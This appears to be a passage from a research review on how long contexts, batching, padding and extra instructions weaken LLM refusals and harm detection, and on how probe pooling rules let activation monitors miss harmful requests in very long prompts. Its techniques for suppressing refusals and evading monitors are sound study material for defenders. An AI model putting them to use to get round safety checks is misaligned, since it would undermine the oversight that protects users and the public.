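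The models may also have become stricter. Ghorbanpour and Fraser show the results for lists only in plots, but they give figures for sentences tested one at a time:

| | Hate speech | Offensive language | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that were harmful | 38% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B: flagged / recall | 71% / 89% | 69% / 89% | 37% / 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: flagged / recall | 46% / 71% | 47% / 77% | 22% / 94% |
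| Mistral 7B: flagged / recall | 70% / 90% | 59% / 84% | 37% / 97% |

The hate-speech figures imply that Llama wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of the harmless sentences when it saw them alone. In the lists, the fraction it flagged was much closer to the true share. If it flagged about 5 per cent of a list that was 5 per cent harmful, its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 5 per cent. Such a large change in strictness would lower recall even if the model had the same information about each sentence. Comparing AUROCs would help distinguish a change in strictness from a loss of information, but that requires a score for each sentence, and the models returned only lists of numbers.

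The researchers' most quoted result, that performance peaks at a share of about 0.25, also partly reflects how they calculated the score. They used *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. A detector that always found 70 per cent of harmful sentences and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones would have a macro-F1 of 66 at a share of 0.05, 80 at 0.25 and 80 at 0.5, so the score would level off even though the detector had not changed. In the experiments, recall for harmful sentences kept rising up to a share of 0.5.

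The kind of harm mattered too. In balanced tests on single sentences, Qwen detected 87 per cent of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59 per cent of implicitly offensive ones. All three models also did better on explicit than implicit harm in lists of 1,500 tokens. The researchers did not test whether this gap widens in longer lists.

### Padding around agent tasks

Finding harm when asked is different from refusing to help with it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied refusals by *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful and benign tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools. The task did not change, so its share of the input fell as the length grew. To limit failures unrelated to length, they used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions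 and a hint about which tool to call first.

With random tokens placed after the task, the four models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
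| GPT-5 | Stayed high up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

*When Refusals Fail* gives two conflicting figures for Grok. The abstract reports a refusal rate of about 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes the rate as half its original 80 per cent. Both figures show that the refusal rate fell, but the size of the drop is unclear.

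#### Loss of competence

A refusal rate is hard to interpret when a model is also losing the ability to do the task. Suppose a model still follows the task in a fraction $c$ of its runs and refuses in a fraction $r$ of those. In the other runs it is confused, and the language model that judges the replies labels a fraction $q$ of them as refusals. The measured refusal rate is then

$$R = c\,r + (1-c)\,q$$

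As competence $c$ falls, $R$ moves from $r$ towards $q$, so $R$ can rise or fall even if the model is just as willing to refuse as before.

Grok's result is therefore almost uninformative about safety. At 200,000 tokens, Grok scored zero on benign tasks, so $c$ was probably close to zero and the refusal rate mostly depended on how the judge labelled failed runs. Its score on harmful tasks also fell sharply, so refusing less often did not make it more successful at them.

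Some of GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals were probably specific to harmful tasks. Its score on benign tasks halved, while its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. If the additional refusals had only been confused replies, both scores should have fallen by about half. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95 to 60 per cent, and that drop combined with halved competence would reduce the harmful-task score to about a third. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The model also refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its competence had fallen further.

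Other measures can make an incompetent model look safe. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test in which 15 frontier models have to piece together a harmful goal from fragments scattered through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The main score counts a reply as safe unless it fully achieves the goal, even if the model never worked out what the goal was.

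A fairer measure would subtract the refusal rate for benign tasks from the refusal rate for harmful tasks at each length. The problem would remain if a confused model could no longer tell the two kinds of task apart, so researchers also need to report the benign score.

#### Late refusals and repeated requests

Some agents in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests refused only after they had called a tool. These late refusals were a small part of the total, but their proportion grew with context length, especially for Grok. The researchers suggest that long contexts weaken a model's early recognition of harm. An agent that refuses late may already have gathered information for the harmful task.

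The four models date from 2025, and the researchers accessed them through commercial services whose safety filters may have affected the results. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a related problem in agents that process images as well as text. As these agents made more tool calls, they more often failed to refuse harmful requests. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced these failures in every model and benchmark, by 7.6 per cent on average.

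The trend with tool calls is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that refuses early makes fewer calls. Reinserting the request is a better test, but it both raises the harmful share of the text and moves the request closer to the answer, so the improvement could come from either change.

### Position with the share held fixed

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, separated position from share. They placed one harmful question in a numbered batch of benign questions, usually school-level maths problems, and asked the model to answer them all. In batches of seven, they moved the harmful question and kept everything else the same. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer:

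| Model | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 48 | 42 | 19 | 5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 37 | 17 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 51 | 54 | 44 | 39 | 33 |

All three models were safest when the harmful question came last. The length and the share did not change, so neither can explain the difference. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.3, which still gave harmful answers to a third of the questions placed last.

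A harmful question at the start is followed by six benign questions before the decision token, while one at the end is followed by none. Later text cannot change the activations at the request, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also notes. The higher failure rate for early questions therefore suggests a loss of signal after the harmful words.

Hadeliya and colleagues found a similar pattern for competence. In both models they compared, performance on a harmful task fell faster when padding came after the task than when it came before. Long text after an instruction may weaken the instruction's effect in general, whether the model would have followed it or refused it.

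The results for detection are different. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists of 1,500 tokens with a share of 0.25, the models generally found harmful sentences most often in the first third and least often in the last. The exception was Mistral, which did slightly better in the middle third than in the first on two of the three datasets. The guard models that Chen and colleagues tested did best when the harmful span was at either end of a prompt.

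The form of the answer may explain part of this disagreement. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked for sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that ended its answer too soon would mainly miss later sentences. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that a model refuses most reliably at the position where it detects harm best.

### Several tasks at once

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the number of questions matters more than the amount of text. They added irrelevant text containing no questions to a batch of 12 questions, which lengthened the input from 936 to 4,000 tokens and reduced the harmful share of it by more than three quarters. Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers hardly changed, going from 82 to 79 per cent.

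In all three models used for this test, the rate of harmful answers rose steeply with the first few questions added to the batch, then levelled off. In Llama and Qwen, it did not rise further between 12 and 90 questions. If the harmful share directly controlled refusal, the rate should have kept rising.

The overall size of the effect is less certain. Llama gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of the questions when it received each one alone and 55 per cent when it received them in a batch of 12. But the batch instructions also discouraged refusing, so the extra questions may not explain the whole increase. The comparisons of length and position are more reliable because the researchers kept those instructions the same.

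Another comparison suggests that unfinished tasks matter more than benign text. Llama gave no harmful answers when the harmful question followed solved maths problems of the same kind, even with 128 problems and more than 6,000 tokens. The batch of unsolved problems was about 900 tokens long. The two inputs also differed in their instructions and in the position of the harmful question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfinished tasks.

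#### The refusal reading and training

Kim and colleagues also measured the refusal direction at the last token of the input. The reading fell as the batch grew, and fell further when the other questions were unrelated maths problems than when they were related to the harmful one. Refusals fell in the same way. GPT-5.3 gave harmful answers 52 per cent of the time with unrelated questions and 42 per cent with related ones. For Phi-4 the figures were 65 and 12 per cent. The type of benign text therefore matters. The view that models judge the whole context predicts this, but dilution could also explain it if the last token mostly reflects the maths.

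The attention measurements give less support to dilution here. The models attended more to the harmful question when they gave a harmful answer than when they did not. However, the researchers measured attention while the model was writing the answer, and a model has to attend to a question to answer it, so the result does not show that attention was high when the model decided whether to refuse.

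Kim and colleagues then trained Llama and Phi-4 to prefer replies that refused only the harmful question in a batch. They trained on 500 batches of five questions and tested on batches of 12. Averaged over the harmful question's position in the batch, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 41.3 to 0.5 per cent, while its accuracy on batches of maths problems rose slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies lowered the rate only to 23.8 per cent. Training may have strengthened a weak harmfulness signal or taught the model to use one that was already there. Either way, the trained Llama could still refuse harmful questions in inputs of this length and with this share of harmful text.

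### Neutral instructions

Extra instructions can reduce refusals even when the prompt has no batch of questions. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, reports that adding neutral instructions can make models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

The researchers looked for the cause in Qwen3 1.7B, using differences between average activations to find sets of directions related to refusal, harm and instructions. The sets partly overlapped, and the neutral instructions appeared to shift the geometry of refusal. When those instructions were present, adding a refusal direction computed without them did not restore refusal, but adding directions related to instructions and unrelated to refusal did restore it.

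A lower reading along a fixed direction may therefore reflect this shift rather than a loss of information. The steering result also suggests that neutral instructions do more than weaken the usual refusal direction, since strengthening that direction should otherwise have helped. However, the evidence about activations comes from one very small model.

#### An instruction about the answer format

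In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a single extra instruction. They selected 154 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly as multiple choice.

They estimated refusal from the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5 per cent of the model's refusals and only 1.7 per cent of its other replies. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, this probability was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to answer with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05. The effect was the same whether the instruction was in the system message, which sets up the conversation, or in the user's message, and it held for three different wordings. A sentence that only introduced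 the question as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

The instruction was only a few sentences long, so neither length nor a small change in the harmful share can plausibly explain the drop. Its content matters because it asks for a reply with no room for a refusal. Qwen3 8B behaved similarly in this test.

The activations in Llama showed a similar pattern. At layer 11, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions and about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The two formats differed in both the options and the instruction, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction. In Qwen, the difference between formats was weak and noisy.

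To test more directly whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal probability rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The two therefore compete, but these heads account for only a small part of the lost refusals. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

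Some of the drop in refusals might be reasonable. A single-letter answer usually reveals less than a written explanation of the same hazardous topic, so a model that judges the whole request might refuse it less often. Epifantsev and colleagues cannot rule this out because they measured refusal, not harmfulness.

### Completed benign exchanges

If benign text weakened refusal just by taking up space, a long history of ordinary questions and helpful answers should weaken it too. Dai and Patel tested this with four models in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) by placing example exchanges before a harmful request. The assistant helped in every example, but the request was harmless in the benign examples and harmful in the others. To estimate the effect of the benign examples, they fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the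 number of benign ones.

They modelled the probability $P$ that the model would comply with the final request as

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

where $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. A negative $\beta_2$ means that benign examples make compliance less likely. Doubling $N_b + 1$ multiplies the odds of compliance by $2^{\beta_2}$:

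| Model | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 13% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 12% lower |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 | No significant change |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.032 | 2% higher |

This only partly isolates the effect of the benign examples. Every context in the regression also contained at least eight harmful examples, and the benign ones may have worked by offsetting them. Dai and Patel also ran contexts with only benign examples, but they plot those results without analysing them separately.

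One comparison for Llama suggests that the benign examples did more than offset the harmful ones. Llama complied with 33.8 per cent of the harmful requests when given no examples, and its compliance rate was about 10 percentage points lower when given 48 benign examples followed by 16 harmful ones. Each example could be up to 2,000 characters long, so the benign ones could add up to 96,000. A long benign history can therefore coincide with more refusals, the opposite of what we would expect from simple dilution. These histories resemble the benign filler turns in Husieva and Alvarez's study, but Dai and Patel measured the model's replies, not its activations.

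Position also mattered here. With 32 examples of each kind, the susceptible models complied more often when the harmful examples were closest to the final request than when they came first. The difference was about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The order hardly affected GPT-OSS.

Training can change how a model responds to benign examples. In a version of OLMo with only ordinary fine-tuning, benign examples increased compliance with harmful requests ($\beta_2 = 0.092$), but this increase disappeared after preference training. Like the batch training by Kim and colleagues, this suggests that some failures around benign text come from what a model has learned to do with that text, and not from the amount of it alone.

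The table brings together the main comparisons, with what each one held fixed.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Direction of effect | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a list (Ghorbanpour and Fraser) | Harmful share | Recall fell | Behaviour |
| Harmful share of a list (Ghorbanpour and Fraser) | Length | Recall rose with the share | Behaviour |
| Position in a list (Ghorbanpour and Fraser) | Length and share | Recall was generally highest near the start | Behaviour |
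| Padding around agent tasks (Hadeliya and colleagues) | The task | Refusals rose, fell or stayed high, depending on the model | Behaviour |
| Irrelevant text in a batch (Kim and colleagues) | Number of questions | Almost no change in refusal | Behaviour |
| Number of questions in a batch (Kim and colleagues) | Number of harmful questions | Refusal fell, then levelled off | Behaviour and activations |
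| Position in a batch (Kim and colleagues) | Length and share | Refusal was highest at the end | Behaviour |
| Neutral instructions (*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*) | The harmful goal | Refusal fell | Behaviour and activations |
| Answer-format instruction (Epifantsev and colleagues) | Question and options | Refusal fell | Probability of the first word; activations for the whole format |
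| Number of benign examples (Dai and Patel) | Number of harmful examples | Compliance fell in two models, rose slightly in one and did not change significantly in one | Behaviour |

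## Whether the signal survives at the harmful words themselves

Most of these experiments measured what a model wrote, or its activation at the last token. Neither measurement shows whether the harmfulness signal is still present at the harmful words. A probe that scores every token can test this, but researchers usually report a single score for the whole input, and the way they pool the token scores can hide a strong signal.

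### How pooling creates and removes dilution

Suppose a probe gives token $j$ a score $s_j$ in an input of $T$ tokens, and higher scores indicate harm. The two simplest pooling rules are the mean and the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{j}\, s_j$$

An attention-weighted mean uses weights that the probe computes from each token's activation $x_j$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j\, s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q^{\top}x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^{\top}x_k}}$$

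The probe learns the vector $q$ during training. It computes its weights with the same softmax function as attention inside the model, so a long input can dilute them in the same way.

Two other rules look for a short stretch of high scores. A moving average gives the most recent tokens the most weight, and the probe keeps its highest value:

$$\max_j\, m_j, \qquad m_j = \alpha\, s_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0$$

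A rolling window averages every run of $w$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$\max_{t}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

If a harmful span has 20 consecutive tokens that each score +6, and the filler tokens around it each score −1, the mean score with 20 filler tokens is (120 − 20) / 40 = 2.5. With 980 filler tokens, the mean is (120 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.86. The maximum is 6 in both cases.

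The table adds an input with 900,000 filler tokens and a harmless input of 1,000 tokens in which one stray token scores +6. Each token's attention weight is proportional to $e^{s_j}$, so a harmful token gets about 1,100 times the weight of a filler token. The moving average uses $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Pooling rule | 20 filler tokens | 980 filler tokens | 900,000 filler tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
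|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 5.99 | 5.70 | −0.83 | 2.66 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Moving average | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 2.5 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Rolling window of 40 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.83 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses the harmful span once there are more than 120 filler tokens, and the attention-weighted mean misses it after about 132,000. The maximum always catches the span but gives the stray token the same score. The 10-token window best separates the span from the stray token. The 40-token window gives the span a lower score because harmful tokens fill only half of it. That score does not fall further as the input grows, because it depends on the harmful share of the window rather than of the whole input.

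The harmful tokens score +6 throughout the table, so a lower pooled score is not evidence that the model represents the harmful words differently.

#### When a new threshold can repair the mean

A mean of −0.86 is still above the −1 of a purely harmless input, so a lower threshold might separate the two, depending on how much the token scores vary. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the mean over a 1,000-token input has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the harmful span raises that mean by 0.14. The AUROC would then be about 0.94, and an operator could recover most of the lost detections by lowering the threshold.

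In an input of 900,000 tokens, the harmful span raises the mean score by only 0.00016, while the mean varies randomly by about 0.002. The AUROC falls to about 0.52, so no threshold on the mean reliably separates harmful inputs from benign ones. The harmful tokens still have an average score of 6, but averaging over the whole input removes almost all of that information.

### The cost of searching a long input

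As with chunked detection, a rule that keeps the highest score causes more false alarms as harmless inputs grow. If each of $M$ windows has an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance for the whole input is

$$1 - (1-p)^M$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, an input of 1,000 windows has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. An input of 900,000 tokens, which contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows, has a 59 per cent chance. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require $p$ to be about 1 in 9 million. An operator can lower $p$ by raising the threshold, but then misses more harmful spans with modest scores.

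Real windows are not independent, because neighbouring windows overlap and files in the same code repository resemble each other. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in the same inputs, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

Averaging within each window reduces this problem. With the same standard deviation of 2, the highest of 900,000 filler tokens would typically score about 9 and the highest of the 20 harmful tokens about 10, so a plain maximum would often not distinguish the two. An average over ten tokens varies about a third as much as a single token, so the highest filler window would score about 2 and the highest harmful window more than 6.

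### Pooling on shorter text

Averaging works much better when the evidence runs through the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, using activations from Llama 3.3 70B and inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. They tested the mean, the maximum, the last token, a rolling window of 40 tokens, an attention-weighted mean, and a softmax-weighted mean whose weights depend on the token scores.

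The attention-weighted, softmax-weighted and plain means performed best, with only small differences between them. Using the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the rolling window came close to the best rules only on a dataset of conversations between doctors and patients. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of its tokens, but that in the medical dataset they may depend on particular words. The plain mean worked best with few training examples, presumably because it has no weights to learn.

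These results do not show that the same rules would work on a short request in a long document. The softmax-weighted mean weighted each token in proportion to $e^{s_j/5}$. In the worked example, a harmful token would get only about four times the weight of a filler token, and the pooled score would fall below zero after about 490 filler tokens.

One example shows how pooling can lose a signal even in a short prompt. The probe gave "jammer" a high score for stakes but put the most attention weight on "research" and "purposes", which had low scores, so it classified the prompt as low-stakes.

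#### Learned weights and long replies

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a case where learned weights did worse than a plain mean. They trained probes to predict whether the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B would label a chat model's reply unsafe. To make the probes work across chat models, they described each token of the reply by the angles between its activation and the activations of 600 reference prompts.

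With these features, attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the two were close for short replies, but attention pooling was substantially worse for long ones. On Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations, the largest remaining gap was at middle lengths, so the gap did not simply grow with length.

Unsafe replies were rare, so the probe had little data for learning which tokens to weight. Giving unsafe replies more weight in training narrowed the gap but did not close it. On ordinary activations the two rules performed about equally well, so the failure is specific to this combination of pooling and features. The labels also applied to whole replies, many of which may have been harmful throughout. The study is a reason not to assume that a probe will learn to weight the right tokens, but it does not test what happens when benign text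 surrounds a harmful span.

#### Using the last token alone

A probe that reads only the last token doesn't need to combine scores, but it depends on the model to carry the information to that token. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that reading only the last token worked better in its detector than averaging over all tokens, scoring 86.3 versus 84.1 on one Llama model. Adding 50 benign tokens after adversarial prompts lowered the detector's F1 by 1.3 points, and adding 200 lowered it by 4.8. Since the benign text came after the request, the loss must have occurred between the request and the last token.

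The last token worked best in this study and worst in that of McKenzie and colleagues, perhaps partly because the probes detect different properties. But the best pooling rule changed even between similar tasks in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), where the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. The ranking of pooling rules on one task is therefore a weak guide to their ranking on another.

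### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling on far longer inputs in January 2026. Their probes used activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, and chose the thresholds on short prompts too. For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

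To make the long harmless prompts, they started with ordinary coding requests from users. They had Gemini recall several GitHub repositories related to each request, kept those with permissive licences, and put the code before or after the request. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit. They made the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests, which they placed at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

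Many of the harmful requests in the long attacks also appeared in the short training data. Removing these left 436 of the 2,147 long attacks for evaluation. Nearly all the published miss rates match a whole number of misses out of 231 prompts, so the final harmful test set probably contained about half of the 436. The harmless test set had 812 long prompts.

Besides the rules already described, Kramár and colleagues tested a design called *MultiMax*. It computes several different scores for each token, one for each of its heads, takes the maximum of each score over the whole input, and adds the maxima together. Their rolling-window probe also has several heads. Within each window of ten tokens, it uses a weighted average:

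$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. The probe then keeps the highest $\bar{v}_t$. Dividing by the weights inside the window means that tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute it.

| Training | Pooling in the test | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
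|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear probe, mean | Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe | MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | MultiMax | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
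| Rolling-window probe | MultiMax | 1.7% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Attention probe, with long prompts | Attention-weighted mean | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

The mean probe missed almost all long attacks but only 13.7 per cent of short ones. The attention probe did little better on long attacks, missing 87.9 per cent, and it flagged none of the long harmless prompts. These results conflict with Kramár and colleagues' own statement that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms.

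#### Changing only the pooling rule

The first four rows contain the best evidence that pooling caused these misses. The researchers trained the moving-average probe as a linear probe with mean pooling, then changed the pooling rule when they used it, which cut the miss rate from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent. Switching the attention probe to MultiMax cut it from 87.9 per cent to zero. The probes had learned to give high scores to harmful tokens, but the original pooling rules masked those scores. The researchers selected a version and a threshold separately for each pooling rule, so the two probes in each pair were trained the same way but may not have identical weights.

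False alarms on long prompts also rose, from 0.5 to 13.6 per cent for the linear probe and from zero to 44.0 per cent for the attention probe. The attention probe's increase probably comes from its training, which does not penalise a high score on a harmless token if the probe also gives that token little weight. MultiMax ignores the weights, so those high scores can cause false alarms.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a similar mismatch on other topics. With a direction computed at the last token, taking the maximum score over all tokens gave a lower AUROC than scoring the last token alone in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10 for truthfulness. Taking the maximum works best with a probe trained to score every token, but the study did not compute directions from all tokens, so it shows only that a direction suited to one token may not suit the others.

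A miss rate of zero is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82.1 per cent of the long harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished the two. The rolling-window probe's result is much more convincing because both of its error rates were low.

#### How secure the rolling-window result is

If there were 231 long attacks, the selected probe missed 7. With so few errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 per cent. Kramár and colleagues also chose this probe after comparing designs on the test data, so its results may be slightly better than they would be on new data.

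The result also depends on the threshold. When the researchers weighted errors on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as misses, instead of ten times, the selected probe flagged only 0.4 per cent of long harmless prompts but missed 10.0 per cent of long attacks. The attention probe missed 92.2 per cent of those attacks, and the mean missed all of them. The pooling rules still differ widely at this threshold, but the figure of 3.0 per cent no longer holds.

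An automated search supports the choice of a maximum, though not independently. Kramár and colleagues searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones that take a maximum over tokens. The final design missed 4.8 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.7 per cent of long harmless prompts. But the search judged designs partly on long prompts, which directly favoured rules that work on them.

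The researchers also asked language models to detect misuse in the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1 per cent of the long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4 per cent, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4 per cent. All three flagged fewer than 1 per cent of long harmless prompts. Only Flash Lite did worse on long attacks than on short ones, so a capable model can find a harmful request in a very long prompt without a special pooling rule.

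#### Training on long prompts

Training an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones reduced its miss rate from 87.9 to 1.3 per cent. An attention-weighted mean with suitable learned weights can therefore detect a harmful request among a million tokens.

Training on short prompts probably does not teach a probe to put enough weight on harmful tokens in long inputs, because short prompts require a smaller gap between the exponents for harmful and filler tokens. As with attention inside the model, the necessary gap grows with the logarithm of the input length. For 20 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight, the gap must be 2.2 among 180 filler tokens and 10.7 among 900,000.

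Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe achieved similar error rates without that expense.

The comparison between the two is approximate because the long-trained probe probably had a different test set. Unlike the other results, its error rates do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231 attacks or 812 harmless prompts. Even on the same test set, the difference between 1.3 and 3.0 per cent would amount to only a few prompts.

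### Requiring more than one high score

Kramár and colleagues drew their long harmless prompts from ordinary coding requests. Expert text full of alarming words is harder for a probe that keeps the highest score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* proposes averaging the $K$ best windows instead of keeping only one:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{z}_t$$

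where $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score in a window of 16 tokens and $\mathcal{T}_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring windows. The study uses $K = 8$.

The eight windows can overlap, so the evidence does not have to come from eight different places. In the worked example, the harmful span of 20 tokens would score 5.8, and the single stray token would score −0.6. A harmless chemical name of five tokens at +6 each would still score 1.2, so the rule filters out isolated spikes better than it filters out technical phrases.

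The study compared three rules on requests about chemical weapons and harmless chemistry questions. It used a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates:

| Pooling rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention probe | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Softmax-weighted 16-token windows | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the best 8 windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |

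The rolling-window attention probe, the design Kramár and colleagues selected, came last in all three models. The difference between the other two rules is small, and for Llama it is within the variation between training runs, but the same rule did better each time. A penalty for uneven scores in harmless examples improved the results a little further.

These exchanges about dangerous materials averaged around 3,000 tokens, so the study does not show how the rules compare at 900,000. It also reports that performance still gets worse in long professional conversations with many technical terms. These conversations can produce many high-scoring windows, so requiring eight offers little protection.

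### What a detection shows about the harmful words

The selected Gemini probe was trained on short prompts and still flagged 97 per cent of the long attacks. The simplest explanation is that the signal it detects in short prompts was still present at the harmful words. This counts against the strongest version of the dilution view, that a long input weakens the signal everywhere.

How much this evidence counts depends on where the harmful requests were in the prompt. A request at the start has the same token scores with or without a million tokens of code after it, so detecting it tests only the rule for pooling token scores. Requests at the end or before the last repository are the informative ones, because the model has already processed a lot of code when it reaches them.

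Kramár and colleagues give only one miss rate for all three positions. If the positions were equally common, there were about 77 attacks at each. Even if all seven of the selected probe's misses were at one position, it would have caught 91 per cent of the attacks there, so the signal must have survived in most of the requests that came after large amounts of code. The mean missed 229 of the 231 attacks, so on the same assumption it missed at least 75 at the start of the prompt, where the code could not have changed the scores.

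#### The surrounding code as a possible trigger

The selected probe missed 3.0 per cent of long attacks and 8.6 per cent of short ones. Surrounding a request with code should not make its words easier to detect. The long attacks came from a different set of requests. Those requests may have been more obvious, or some of the code may have triggered the probe.

The researchers chose repositories related to each request. If they did the same for the attacks, as the description of a similar method suggests, a request for help with an exploit may have been placed among security tools. The selected probe rarely flagged ordinary code, but it flagged 6.7 per cent of short, legitimate questions about cybersecurity. The low false-alarm rate on ordinary repositories therefore does not rule out false detections in security code.

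The mean caught only two of the attack prompts, which limits this explanation. If most of the code in those prompts had looked harmful, the mean should have risen enough to catch more. But a few high-scoring windows would hardly affect the mean, and one is enough for a rolling-window probe to flag a prompt. Replacing the harmful request with a harmless one while keeping the same repositories would show how often the code alone causes a detection, but Kramár and colleagues do not report that control.

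#### Presence and size

Even if the harmful words caused every detection, their scores could still have been lower than in a short prompt. In the worked example, a drop from +6 to +1 would leave the span above a threshold of zero, so the miss rate would not change. But to produce a detection, the harmful words had to score above a threshold that no window of code reached in about 99 per cent of the harmless prompts. Their signal was therefore still strong compared with ordinary code.

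Measuring a change in size requires the scores at the harmful words themselves. For a request with $n$ tokens, a researcher could calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j^{\text{after filler}} - s_j^{\text{alone}}\big)$$

for filler of different lengths and subjects. A value near zero would mean that the local signal was unchanged, and no pooling rule could affect the answer.

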